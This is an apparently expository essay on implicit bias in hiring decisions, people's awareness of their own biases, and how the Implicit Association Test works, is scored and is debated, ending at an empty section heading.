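Ambiguity matters because it lets people choose the reason they give for a decision. An employer has to explain turning down an outstanding applicant or hiring a hopeless one. When applicants have mixed records, the employer can point to one person's strengths and another's weaknesses without saying anything false. Many important decisions are like this. By the time a firm has reduced a hundred applications to a shortlist of five, all five can probably do the job, and they are likely to be good at different things. So a firm could treat every outstanding and every hopeless applicant fairly and still discriminate in most of its hard decisions.

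The experiment identifies the cases in which bias is most likely to appear, but it doesn't show whether the participants were hiding their bias from themselves. When nearly everyone recommends the strong candidates and rejects the weak ones, race has little room to make a difference. A person who consciously believes a stereotype might also rely on it more when a candidate's record is unclear, just as a doctor relies more on a patient's age when test results are inconclusive. The 2020 reversal in the police chief experiment is also a reason to be cautious about assuming that students today would respond as students did in the 1990s.

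### When treatment produces the evidence

Unlike Hannah, who was on tape and behaved the same whoever watched, an applicant in an interview can react to the person judging her. If the manager is cold towards Laura, she may become nervous and give worse answers, and he will then have accurate evidence that she interviewed badly.

In 1974 Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper investigated this in two linked experiments. In the first, White participants interviewed Black and White applicants whom the researchers had trained to behave in a standard way. The interviewers sat further away from the Black applicants, made more speech errors with them and ended their interviews sooner.

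In the other experiment, every applicant was White, and the researchers trained interviewers to imitate both styles. Some applicants received the friendlier treatment that White applicants had received before, and others the more distant treatment that Black applicants had received. Observers judged that the applicants treated distantly performed worse and seemed more nervous. Since all the applicants were White, the difference could not come from their race or from the observers' beliefs about race.

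Together, the experiments show how treatment can become self-fulfilling. *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986), a review in *Science*, describes how people act on their expectations, even mistaken ones, in ways that draw out behaviour that seems to confirm them. But neither experiment followed this process from beginning to end. The Black applicants in the interviews were following their training, so nobody measured how the colder treatment affected them. The interviewers may also have kept their distance because they felt uncomfortable, without having any particular stereotype in mind.

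An interviewer's choice of questions can have a similar effect. Darley and Gross point to experiments from the late 1970s in which participants prepared to interview someone to find out whether that person was an extravert. They mostly chose questions about extraverted behaviour, and the people they interviewed then behaved in a more extraverted way. Similarly, a manager who doubts Laura's commitment might ask her how she would cope with late meetings, but ask David where he hopes to be in five years. Laura would spend her interview discussing obstacles while David talked about his ambitions, and the manager's notes would accurately record the difference.

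This makes the bias harder to find. Someone who reviewed only the interview notes might conclude that David deserved the job. Swapping the names on the notes would not reveal the bias, because the manager's treatment of the two applicants has already affected their content. An investigator would have to compare how the manager treats equally good applicants from the moment they walk in.

### Unaware, or unwilling to say?

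These experiments can all show that the group of the person being judged affected a decision, but the people who made the decision may have known about the influence even if they deny it. The lawyers in the jury experiments, for instance, had a reason not to mention race, since the law forbids them to use it.

Researchers often ask participants at the end of an experiment what influenced them. If someone admits that race or gender did, and the data show this influence, that is good evidence of awareness. A denial is much less informative, because the participant may have noticed the influence and forgotten it, the question may have been too vague, or the true answer may be embarrassing.

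Even a sincere-looking belief in one's own objectivity is ambiguous evidence of unnoticed bias. In *Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy*, Gawronski and colleagues took the link between self-rated objectivity and bias as a sign that people do not notice their biased weighting. In their 2022 article, Gawronski and colleagues more cautiously accepted that some participants might have wanted to look good. The 2007 finding that feeling objective increases bias is harder to explain that way. Still, a person who feels objective might notice that he is relying on a stereotype and see nothing wrong with it.

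A stronger design tests whether bias persists in people who are motivated and able to correct it. In a 2003 study by Gawronski, Daniel Geschke and Rainer Banse, participants read descriptions of ambiguous behaviour by Germans and Turks. They interpreted the behaviour more negatively when the person was Turkish. Participants who were highly motivated to avoid prejudice showed the same bias as everyone else.

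Another finding makes the study more persuasive. Gawronski and colleagues cite the study among several in which scores on indirect measures matched people's stated attitudes quite well if they had little motivation to control prejudice, but hardly at all if they were highly motivated. The motivated participants were apparently adjusting what they said about the group, but their motivation did not remove the bias from their interpretations. One would expect this if they knew that their stated opinions might be prejudiced but did not realise that their reading of an ambiguous act might be too.

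The inference still depends on what "motivated" means. Some people may say they care about fairness only because that is the respectable answer. Others may care about it and still think it reasonable to consider someone's nationality when a situation is unclear. They would be aware of the influence and see no reason to correct it. Paying participants for unbiased answers might strengthen their motivation, but if the bias persisted, a critic could say that the payment was too small. Gawronski and colleagues themselves consider both mechanisms well established, but not yet the claim that they operate unconsciously.

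Another approach is to make the person's group hard to overlook. In Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment, participants learned a candidate's race from a single detail, such as a club membership. Researchers could repeat the experiment but mention race several times. If people discriminate knowingly in this situation, the reminders should not reduce the bias and might increase it. If the bias disappeared, the original participants may not have noticed that race was influencing them. But the reminders might also make the new participants suspect that the experiment was about racism, which would give anyone discriminating knowingly a good reason to stop.

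## What people know about their own biases

Managers can usually say why they hired someone, but people's explanations of their own judgments are often wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in an influential 1977 review. In one experiment they described, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read about a job applicant called Jill, and the researchers varied the details. Some learned that Jill had excellent grades, for example, or that she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. The researchers measured the real effects by comparing the ratings of women who had read a detail with those of women who had not.

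The women were right about what had influenced their ratings of Jill's intelligence, but mostly wrong about what had influenced their other ratings. A separate group, who only guessed how such details would affect someone's opinion, gave much the same answers as the women. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by applying common-sense theories about what usually affects opinions, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the causes. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right.

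Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that this was an unfair test. Each woman read only one version of the application, so she could not know how she would have rated Jill without the spilled coffee. Their objection weakens the claim that people cannot observe the causes of their own judgments, but a manager explaining a single hire has also seen only one version of the application.

People also tend to think that bias affects others more than themselves, which Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the "bias blind spot" in 2002. In one of their experiments, Stanford students compared themselves with other students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that people commonly overrate themselves. Most of the students who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings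 were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest. Pronin's later work suggests that people see less bias in themselves because they search their own thoughts for it and rarely find any, but judge others by what they do. *Tell Me Your Biases* (Gödderz, 2023) cites similar results for bias about social groups. People generally believed they were less biased than others on ten topics, including race, gender and weight.

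Someone could be bad at explaining their decisions and at comparing themselves with others, but still know quite well what comes to mind when they see a face.

### Predicting one's own test results

The weak correlation between people's stated attitudes and their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) does not by itself show that they are unaware of what the test detects, although psychologists long took it as a sign of this. A 2005 meta-analysis put the average correlation at .24. Unawareness could produce a correlation this low, but so could random error in either measure. People may also tone down their answers, or give a considered opinion while the IAT captures a first reaction. Gödderz notes that stated attitudes and IAT scores matched more closely in an experiment in which participants expected a test to check their answers.

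In 2014 Adam Hahn and three colleagues tested this more directly by asking students at an American university to predict their IAT scores. The students first rated how warmly they felt towards various groups. They then looked at pictures from five upcoming IATs, predicted their result on each, and took all five. The tests measured attitudes rather than stereotypes. Three compared White people with Black, Asian and Latino people, and the other two compared adults with children and ordinary people with celebrities.

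Hahn and his colleagues wanted to know whether people could tell their own reactions apart, so for each student they calculated the correlation between the student's five predictions and five scores. This table illustrates the method with two imaginary people and three tests. Higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the first group named.

| Test | Ann predicts | Ann scores | Ben predicts | Ben scores |
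|---|---|---|---|---|
| White over Black people | 1 (slight) | 0.9 | 2 (moderate) | 0.5 |
| White over Asian people | 0 (none) | 0.6 | 1 (slight) | 0.2 |
| Ordinary people over celebrities | −1 (slight, for celebrities) | 0.3 | 0 (none) | −0.1 |

Ann's and Ben's predictions each rise and fall exactly in step with their own scores, so each of them has a within-person correlation of 1, even though Ann thinks she is barely biased and scores high on every test. But on each test Ben predicts more bias than Ann does and shows less. A researcher who calculated the correlation across people, one test at a time, would conclude that neither of them had any insight into their own biases.

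In the four studies by Hahn and his colleagues, the within-person correlation between students' predicted and actual scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) averaged .54. The students' ratings of warmth correlated only .20 with their scores, and explained no further variation in them once the researchers took the predictions into account. Across people, the correlation between predictions and scores was .31. The predictions were about equally accurate whether the researchers described the IAT as a test of true attitudes or of associations learned from the culture, and regardless of how much they explained about the test.

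Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 studies that used the same procedure in the United States, Canada and Germany. In all 17, participants predicted the pattern of their scores, with an average correlation of .56 after correction for skew in the individual results. The correlation was .61 in laboratories but .37 online, where people's predictions stayed closer to the feelings they had already reported. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 studies, including his original set, so other researchers still had to test the finding.

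In 2023, Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi tested whether people could predict their own scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in eight online studies with about 8,000 people. Across 57 topics, participants predicted their scores far better than observers who knew only facts such as their age and sex. But accuracy varied widely between people and topics, and the predictions followed people's stated attitudes more closely than their actual scores. *Further Evidence That People Are Aware of Their Implicit Attitudes* (Andreychik, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) reports accurate predictions on two other popular indirect measures, and *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the result to different ways of asking for the prediction.

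People can predict their own implicit stereotypes as well as their likes and dislikes. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, gave 86 people in Cologne five IATs on gender stereotypes, such as men and mathematics, women and language, or men and careers. The average within-person correlation between predicted and actual scores was .63. It is harder to explain this result by people noticing a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, because most people's feelings about women and men are a poor guide to which of them they link with mathematics. Participants may have noticed how easily each pairing came to mind.

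### Looking inward or working it out

Participants may also have predicted their scores from common knowledge, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Anyone who grew up in Germany knows which sex people associate with mathematics, and could predict a typical score without looking inward. Rahmani Azad and her colleagues tested this by matching each participant's scores with the predictions of another participant, chosen at random, and repeating this 1,000 times. The average correlation fell only from .63 to .56, so most of the accuracy came from shared knowledge.

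The figure of .63 was partly a result of the design. The researchers ran two of the five tests in the reverse order, so anyone who knew the common stereotypes could tell which scores would be positive and which negative. After they allowed for this, the participants' own predictions still helped to explain their scores, but the coefficient was only .21. Their predictions were also always more accurate than a stranger's. The participants seem to have known something about their own biases, but much less than .63 suggests.

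For a better test, Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, chose a subject on which tastes differ. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict their results on IATs that compared plain bread with rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastries. A stranger's predictions correlated much more weakly with people's scores than they had for social groups, at an average of .20 compared with .42. People's own predictions had a correlation of .41 with their scores, compared with .52 for social groups, and this difference was no longer significant after the correction for lopsided results. So people do not need shared cultural assumptions to predict their scores.

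People who correctly predict their scores on indirect measures of attitude may still need their own opinions to do so. Someone who knows that she loves croissants can guess that a test will show it. In most studies this guess will be right, because first reactions and considered opinions usually agree. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris therefore created new attitudes in which the two conflicted. They taught participants about unfamiliar targets in ways that moved their stated opinions in one direction and their scores on an indirect measure in the other. A participant who can sense her automatic reaction should predict the direction of her score correctly, while one who works it out from her opinion should get it backwards.

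In a series of experiments, people mostly failed to predict their own scores on indirect measures. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (2024), an early report on four studies with 4,448 people, found that predictions either had no relation to the scores or were accurate only for people whose reactions and opinions agreed. The project grew to eight experiments with 6,794 people. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports that people's opinions shifted by 0.59 on a standardised scale, while their indirect scores shifted by 0.22 in the opposite direction. Their predictions shifted by 0.37 in the same direction as their opinions. The link between a person's prediction and score was .35 among those whose reactions and opinions agreed, and .06 among those whose reactions and opinions conflicted. The latest version, *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*,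 raises the possibility that people are largely unable to access what indirect measures capture.

The direction of the average prediction is stronger evidence than the figure of .06, since people who could sense their reactions should not have been wrong as a group. The .06 is weaker because random error in the test, which nobody can predict, can make a person's score contradict their opinion. Sorting people by whether their scores and opinions conflict would tend to put more of these cases in the group with conflicts.

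Those who think people are aware of their implicit biases can point to Hahn's original studies, in which people's predictions matched their IAT scores far better than their stated feelings did. People could not have predicted so well by copying their stated feelings, though they could have combined those feelings with what they knew about their culture. Predictions about bread are harder to explain this way, but a person might still base them on remembering which shelf she goes to in the bakery.

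Another reply is that the new attitudes were too faint to notice. In Gödderz's account, people become aware of an automatic reaction only if it is strong enough and they pay attention to it. The participants had only just met these targets, and their opinions had shifted almost three times as far as their indirect scores. A stereotype known since childhood might be easier to sense. But this reply also implies that people will miss their weaker biases.

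Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, offer some support for the idea that people can sense their automatic reactions directly. In a study of 204 people, they showed some participants a new stimulus 30 times, too briefly to notice, and did not show it to the others. Only those exposed to it accurately predicted their own automatic reactions. They had no facts about the stimulus to reason from, so they may have sensed a reaction that repetition had strengthened. However, the exposure could also have changed their considered opinion of the stimulus, and they could have inferred their reaction from that opinion.

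On current evidence, people probably sense some of their reactions, especially strong ones, and infer the rest from their opinions and what they know about the world. When their opinions or knowledge mislead them, what they can sense is often not enough to correct the error.

### What counts as being aware

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who infers their own attitude from evidence is aware of it. In *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness*, Berger contrasts two ways of knowing one's own mind. When a man is asked where his father lives, the answer simply comes to him, and he knows that he believes it. If a psychiatrist persuades him that he blames his father for all his problems, he knows about that belief too, but in the way he might know about a liver disease, from other people's testimony and from the symptoms.

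Berger proposes that an attitude is explicit only if a person can be aware of it directly. It is implicit if they are unaware of it, or if their awareness seems to them to come from inference or observation. On this definition, someone could predict all their IAT scores correctly and the attitudes would still be implicit if the predictions felt like inferences.

The philosopher Jules Holroyd has similarly argued that people learn of their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that the participants in Hahn's studies predicted their scores before taking the tests, and nobody can observe behaviour that has not yet happened. This is true, but people can extrapolate from earlier behaviour. For example, someone who has been nervous before every exam can predict that they will be nervous before the next one, even if they feel calm now.

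The experiments by Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris do not settle the question as Berger frames it, because his distinction depends on how the awareness seems to the person. People can make an inference too quickly to notice it, so a participant who unknowingly based her prediction on her opinion might sincerely report that she had found the answer by introspection. Asking people whether they sensed a reaction or inferred it would therefore run into the problem that Nisbett and Wilson described.

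### Why the results still surprise people

Many people are surprised by their IAT results, which is puzzling if they can predict the pattern. Part of the explanation is that they use milder words than researchers do. Gödderz gives the example of a person whose results show a "strong" preference for White over Black people and a "moderate" one for White over Asian people, but who might have predicted a "mild" preference and "little to no" preference. This person has correctly sensed that the first preference is stronger, which is all that a within-person correlation requires, but the feedback will sound much worse than they expected.

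Goedderz and Hahn compared how people predicted their reactions to bread and to social groups, for which the average strength of preference on the IAT was the same. Participants used the whole scale for bread, up to "a lot more positive", but rarely went beyond "slightly more positive" for social groups, even when their scores were just as extreme. This narrow range also made it hard to tell from the predictions who was more biased than whom. Across people, predictions and IAT scores correlated at .39 for bread and only .21 for social groups.

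Embarrassment probably accounts for much of the difference, since few people mind admitting a strong preference for cake. People may also not know what "slight" and "strong" mean when applied to racial preferences. They learn what a strong food preference looks like by hearing friends talk about food they love, but they seldom hear anyone compare the strength of their racial preferences. Researchers set the cut-offs for "slight" and "strong" IAT scores by convention, and people outside the field have no way of knowing where they are.

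Labels explain only part of people's surprise. Goedderz and Hahn ran four preregistered studies to test whether people are surprised because the feedback sounds harsh, because they are pretending, or because they had never paid attention to their reactions. They concluded that inattention was the main reason, and that people are surprised until they attend to how they react. Goedderz calls such reactions "preconscious", meaning that a person can become aware of them but usually isn't. Similarly, people can hear a clock ticking whenever they listen for it but may not notice it for hours.

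Other experiments support this account. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski found that people who predicted their reactions to pictures of minority groups became more willing to say that they were racially biased. The feelings they reported also moved closer to their IAT scores. Rahmani Azad and her colleagues report that taking the IAT without predicting the result made no noticeable difference, so the participants were not just being more honest because they knew that researchers were measuring them. They seem to have learned something new by looking at the pictures and asking themselves how they felt.

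### Knowing a stereotype and noticing its influence

In the prediction studies, researchers told people which groups to think about, showed them pictures, and asked them to attend to their reactions. The manager gets no such prompting when he reads applications. Even if he could predict, as participants in Cologne did, that he would be quicker to pair women with family than with careers, this would show only that he knows the content of his stereotype. He might still not notice that it had lowered his rating of Laura.

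People can sometimes notice a bias as it influences them. Berger cites a 2001 study in which more than half the participants noticed while taking an IAT that they were not responding as they thought they should. But an IAT makes this unusually easy, because people can feel themselves slowing down. The manager reads each application once and has no such cue when he decides that Laura's degree is less relevant than David's experience.

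Berger points out that people are often unaware of the effects of their explicit attitudes too, since nobody could list everything their belief in simple arithmetic leads them to do. A manager who would readily say that women leave jobs sooner might still think he had judged a woman purely on her record. His stereotype would be explicit, but its effect on his decision would be implicit bias.

It is still unclear how often people are unaware of their own biases. *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* (Gawronski and Corneille, 2024) reviews the evidence that people are unaware of the content, source or influence of their attitudes. It describes strong evidence for each kind of unawareness as "surprisingly scarce".

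Researchers could adapt the prediction method to find out. They could have managers rate dozens of applications in which names, ages and accents vary at random, then ask them to estimate how much each factor had changed their ratings. Every manager would see many versions, which would address Smith and Miller's objection to the experiment with Jill. The researchers would also need to compare each manager's estimates with those of an outsider who had never seen the ratings. If the outsider's estimates were equally accurate, the managers might only be repeating common beliefs about bias in hiring.

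## How the Implicit Association Test works and what its scores contain

Asking the manager whether he links men with careers may not reveal the stereotype, because he may be hiding it or may never have noticed it. According to *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024), Project Implicit, which offers the test online, long defined implicit attitudes and stereotypes as those that people are "unwilling or unable to report".

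An indirect measure doesn't ask people about their stereotypes, so it doesn't rely on them to be honest or self-aware. A manager who hides his stereotype and one who has never noticed it could get the same score.

### Seven blocks of sorting

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the IAT in 1998, and by late 2023 people had completed more than 40 million tests on Project Implicit's website. The test relies on the idea that people sort more easily when two things they associate with each other share a key. In the first published version, people sorted the names of flowers and insects along with pleasant and unpleasant words. Most people like flowers better than insects, so they are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words.

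In a version about gender and careers, the manager sees one word at a time. It may be a man's name such as David, a woman's name such as Laura, a career word such as "salary" or a family word such as "children". He presses E if the word belongs to a category on the left of the screen and I if it belongs to one on the right, as quickly and accurately as he can. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard order, which takes 190 trials:

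| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | Women | 20 |
| 2 | Career | Family | 20 |
| 3 | Men or career | Women or family | 20 |
| 4 | Men or career | Women or family | 40 |
| 5 | Women | Men | 30 |
| 6 | Women or career | Men or family | 20 |
| 7 | Women or career | Men or family | 40 |

In the four combined blocks, names alternate with career and family words. When "Laura" appears in block 4, the manager presses the key he also uses for "children". In block 7, he presses the key he also uses for "salary". Every word has a correct key, and he is never asked his opinion of working women. The test only measures whether he is slower when women's names share a key with career words.

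The manager also has to unlearn the first arrangement before getting used to the second, which would slow him down even if he held no stereotype. Researchers therefore usually have half the participants start with the opposite pairing. They also lengthened block 5 from 20 trials to 30, because the extra practice often keeps the effect of order small.

The choice of words can change the result. In one experiment that Greenwald and colleagues cite, the results differed from the usual ones when the flowers included nettles and poison ivy and the insects included butterflies. People also sort unfamiliar things slowly, so a category they barely know can look like one they dislike.

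The IAT compares two groups, so a high score on the gender and career test could come from a strong link between men and careers, a strong link between women and family, or both. Stereotypes about combinations of groups, such as race and gender, are even harder to measure. When the test contrasts pictures of Black women with pictures of Black men, people seem to sort them by gender and ignore race, so researchers can't yet use it to measure stereotypes that apply specifically to Black women.

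### From response times to a score

The researcher first removes responses that can't be genuine attempts at the task. Researchers usually discard any response that took more than ten seconds, and exclude people who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which suggests they were pressing keys without reading. Some researchers use stricter rules; *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, for example, also discarded single responses faster than 400 milliseconds.

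Mistakes need a penalty, or people could get fast times by being careless. Many versions of the test make people press the correct key after an error before they can continue, and the recorded time includes the correction. In other versions, the researcher replaces the time of each error with the person's average time for correct responses in that block, plus either 600 milliseconds or twice the standard deviation, a measure of how much the person's times vary. The choice between these two penalties made little difference in the sample from *Is the performance at the implicit association test sensitive to feedback presentation?*, where race scores calculated with each correlated at .99.

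The researcher then compares block 3 with block 6 and block 4 with block 7. Each comparison takes the difference between the two average times and divides it by the standard deviation of all the person's times in those two blocks. The D-score is the average of the two results. Here it is for the manager, with invented times in milliseconds:

| Blocks compared | Men with career | Women with career | Difference | Standard deviation | Result |
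|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 780 | 900 | 120 | 300 | 0.40 |
| 4 and 7 | 700 | 775 | 75 | 250 | 0.30 |

His D-score is (0.40 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.35. Scores can range from −2 to 2, and a positive score here means he was faster with the stereotypical pairing. Project Implicit treated 0.15 as the start of a weak bias, 0.35 as the start of a moderate one and 0.65 as the start of a strong one, so it would have told him on its website that his bias was moderate.

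The division stops slow people from looking biased merely because they are slow. If the manager had taken twice as long over every word, the differences and the standard deviations would both have doubled, and his score would still be 0.35. But the division also raises the scores of people with steady response times. A colleague with the same differences but half the standard deviations would score 0.70, which is above the cutoff for a strong bias.

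Critics have also questioned whether a score of zero means no preference. In 2015 Hart Blanton and colleagues argued that the neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean that the usual scoring overstates the share of people who prefer White people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues answer with a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which 9,808 people each took three related tests. For example, the tests might measure whether a woman associates herself with women, women with family, and herself with family. A theory of how the three associations fit together predicts that, if zero means no preference, scores on two of the tests should be uncorrelated in a group that averages zero on the third. The meta-analysis estimated that the correlation disappeared at an average D-score of −0.005, almost exactly as predicted. This is good evidence that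 zero means no preference, but only for readers who accept the theory.

### Other indirect measures

Psychologists have developed more than a dozen indirect measures. In evaluative priming, a face appears briefly before a word, and the person has to say whether the word is good or bad. Someone who recognises bad words faster after Black faces than after White faces gets a score that indicates a more negative reaction to Black people. In the affect misattribution procedure, a face appears briefly before an unfamiliar symbol, often a Chinese character. The person has to ignore the face and judge whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. The score depends on how often people like the symbols that follow each group's faces, not on how fast they respond. Scores on the different tasks usually correlate only weakly, which suggests that the tasks don't all measure the same thing.

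### Why scores and self-reports disagree

If the manager took the IAT again next week, he would probably get a different score. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of .50 between first and second scores across 58 studies. Different parts of the same test agree more closely, with an average internal consistency of .80 across 257 studies. So part of what the test measures is consistent within one sitting but gone by the next. Slow changes in attitude are unlikely to be the reason, since the correlation was about as high over the longest intervals as over gaps of two days or less.

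Unstable scores can't correlate strongly with anything, including self-reports. The 2005 meta-analysis found an average correlation of .24 between IAT scores and self-reports, but a correlation that low could arise even among people who are fully aware of their stereotypes.

In a hypothetical group of 100 managers, 50 link men with careers, 50 don't, and all of them know which they are. If they answer honestly and the IAT makes no errors, their answers and their IAT scores correlate perfectly. If 40 of the 50 who hold the stereotype deny it, only 10 managers admit to it, and the correlation falls to .33. If they are all honest but the IAT has a reliability of .50, random error alone lowers the correlation to .71, the square root of .50.

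| | IAT without error | IAT with reliability of .50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 admit the stereotype | 1.00 | .71 |
| 40 of the 50 deny it | .33 | .24 |

Together, the denials and the error lower the correlation to .33 × .71 = .24, even though every manager knows what he thinks. In real studies, which are often anonymous, four in five people probably wouldn't lie. But self-reports also contain random error, and some people sincerely reject the reaction that the test detects, so much less lying would be enough to produce a correlation this low.

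### Ease or caution

A perfectly stable score might still reflect something other than a stereotype. *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* (Kyle LaFollette, Doroteja Rubez and two colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) examines what makes people slow down on the IAT by reanalysing existing tests on 39 topics, from age and race to economic policy. The sample was 115,601 according to the abstract, while Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used*, counts 109,000 sessions.

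They used a racing diffusion model, which treats each response as a race between the two keys. When "Laura" appears, evidence for each key builds up somewhat erratically, and the person presses the key whose evidence reaches a threshold first. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it is higher when the decision is easier. The threshold represents response caution, or how sure the person wants to be before pressing. The model has a separate parameter for the time taken to see the word and move a finger.

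For a single key, the mean decision time is the threshold divided by the drift rate. The manager could therefore slow down for either of two reasons when women share a key with careers:

| | Threshold | Drift rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 seconds |
| Women with career, if the decision is harder | 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 seconds |
| Women with career, if he is more cautious | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.50 seconds |

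Either change adds a tenth of a second, so the manager's average times aren't enough to tell which one happened. The model can separate them because it also uses his mistakes and the spread of his times. He makes more mistakes if the decision gets harder and fewer if he becomes more cautious. His times also spread out more if the decision gets harder. With the model's random variation set to 1, the standard deviation for a single key rises from 0.25 seconds to 0.35, compared with 0.28 if he becomes more cautious.

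LaFollette and colleagues found that response caution explained significantly more of the variation in D-scores than ease of decision did. Caution was also the best predictor of the biases people reported. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, people tend to be especially cautious on the pairings that go against the stereotype, which raises their scores. Each pairing lasts for 60 trials, so people can decide to slow down for all of them.

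A person who is more cautious by the same amount on both pairings can also get a higher score. With a threshold of 1.5 and the drift rates of 2.5 and 2.0 from the table, the mean decision times are 0.60 and 0.75 seconds. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15 seconds, though the stereotype is no stronger. Dividing by the person's own spread of response times removes only part of the increase.

The result weakens the claim that a D-score directly measures how strongly two ideas are linked. The part of the score that reflects caution may still have something to do with stereotypes, because people who become more careful on only one pairing must be reacting to something about it. Perhaps they find it confusing, or they worry about what their mistakes would reveal. *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing*, an earlier conference poster (LaFollette and Rubez, 2023), found that caution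 distorted scores more on socially sensitive topics, which suggests that worry plays a part. Dolan describes this caution as a conscious effort to avoid mistakes, but the model estimates it from speed and accuracy and does not measure awareness. The researchers say that their study does not invalidate the IAT.

### Can better scoring fix the test?

*Improving the reliability and validity of the IAT with a dynamic model* (Kvam, Irving and colleagues, 2023) attributes the test's instability almost entirely to how researchers score it. Part of the problem is that the D-score is a difference. People's average times on each pairing might have a reliability of .90, which is excellent. But people who are quick on one pairing are usually quick on the other, so the two averages might also correlate at .80. The reliability of the difference would then be only (.90 − .80) ÷ (1 − .80) = .50. Subtraction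 removes most of the real differences between people but keeps the error from both averages.

Kvam and colleagues instead fitted a model that uses every response time and every mistake. It represents ideas such as "young" and "good" as directions in space. The more alike two ideas are to the person taking the test, the smaller the angle between them. The model estimates these angles separately from the person's caution and the time needed to press a key. They report that its estimates had retest reliabilities of about .80 to .90, as high as those of good questionnaires, and predicted outcomes related to contact between groups better than D-scores did.

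Other modelling work is less encouraging. Elder et al. (2024) applied two different models to six sets of race IATs that 2,036 people had taken twice, between a few minutes and two years apart. These models use only whether each response was right or wrong. They separate the influence of an association from the ability to work out the correct key, and one of them also estimates how well people overcome the association when it favors the wrong key. Estimates of the ability to answer correctly were fairly stable from one test to the next, but estimates of the associations, which researchers want to measure, were not. Elder et al. could not tell whether the associations change with the situation or whether the models measured them badly.

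Elder and colleagues' models leave out information contained in response times, which may be why Kvam and colleagues got more consistent results. But high reliability would not prove that a score measures a stereotype, as Schimmack points out in *Willful Incompetence* (2025). A person who always takes extra care on the same pairing would also get consistent scores.

### Does the test measure anything that questions miss?

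Schimmack's main objection is that the IAT may be a poor measure of the same attitudes that people report when asked. In *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020), he argues that researchers have no evidence that it measures a separate, implicit kind of attitude. He also finds no evidence that it improves predictions of behaviour enough to be of practical use once researchers have people's self-reports. A 2025 study gave both sides new data to argue over. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree plan a study together, and *On the relationship between indirect measures* describes how they tested White Americans with several indirect measures and laboratory tasks involving discrimination. (Indirect measures predicted some of the behaviour, though self-reports did so far better, according to Dolan (2026), in *Direct self-reports outperform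 implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*.)

The collaborators used a statistical model to estimate how strongly implicit and explicit attitudes would correlate without measurement error, and got .41, which would make them related but clearly distinct. Schimmack's blog post *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* disputes how they reached this figure. The model defined implicit attitudes as whatever four indirect measures had in common. But evaluative priming loaded only .08 on this shared factor, and the affect misattribution procedure only .25. The factor therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in evaluative priming (.08 squared) and about 6% in the affect misattribution procedure (.25 squared).

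The remainder was mostly the overlap between two versions of the IAT. Their scores might correlate because both measure racial attitudes, or because some people are better than others at switching between sorting rules. The published model assumed that the similarity in procedure contributed nothing to this overlap. When the blog post's analysis instead assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid, the estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rose to .74.

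Schimmack's assumption is also questionable, since nobody has shown that the two procedures are equally valid. The 95% confidence interval around his estimate runs from .56 to .92, so even in his analysis implicit and explicit attitudes are not quite the same. Still, an estimate that rises from .41 to .74 with one assumption is weak evidence for a separate implicit attitude.

Defenders of the test point to evidence that its scores are meaningful. Ratliff and Smith report that 73% of White participants on Project Implicit's website had scores favouring White people, compared with 41% of Black participants. Scores favoured straight people for 62% of heterosexual participants and 27% of gay, lesbian and bisexual ones. The average preference for straight people fell by 65% over thirteen years. Random noise would not produce these patterns, but one would expect them even if the IAT were a noisier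 version of a questionnaire. They are therefore not evidence against Schimmack's objection that the IAT measures nothing that questionnaires don't.

A better answer is that the test can be useful without revealing a hidden attitude. Ratliff and Smith, following Jan De Houwer, treat sorting names and words as behaviour that group membership influences without the person intending it. Researchers can then ask why so many people find one pairing harder, and what changes this, without first settling whether it reflects a hidden attitude. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, argues that attitudes vary with the situation, and that critics are wrong to judge the test as if it measured something as stable as intelligence or height. Both defences are reasonable for research on groups, where averaging removes much of the error, but neither gives an employer a reason to trust one manager's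 score.

### What one person's score can show

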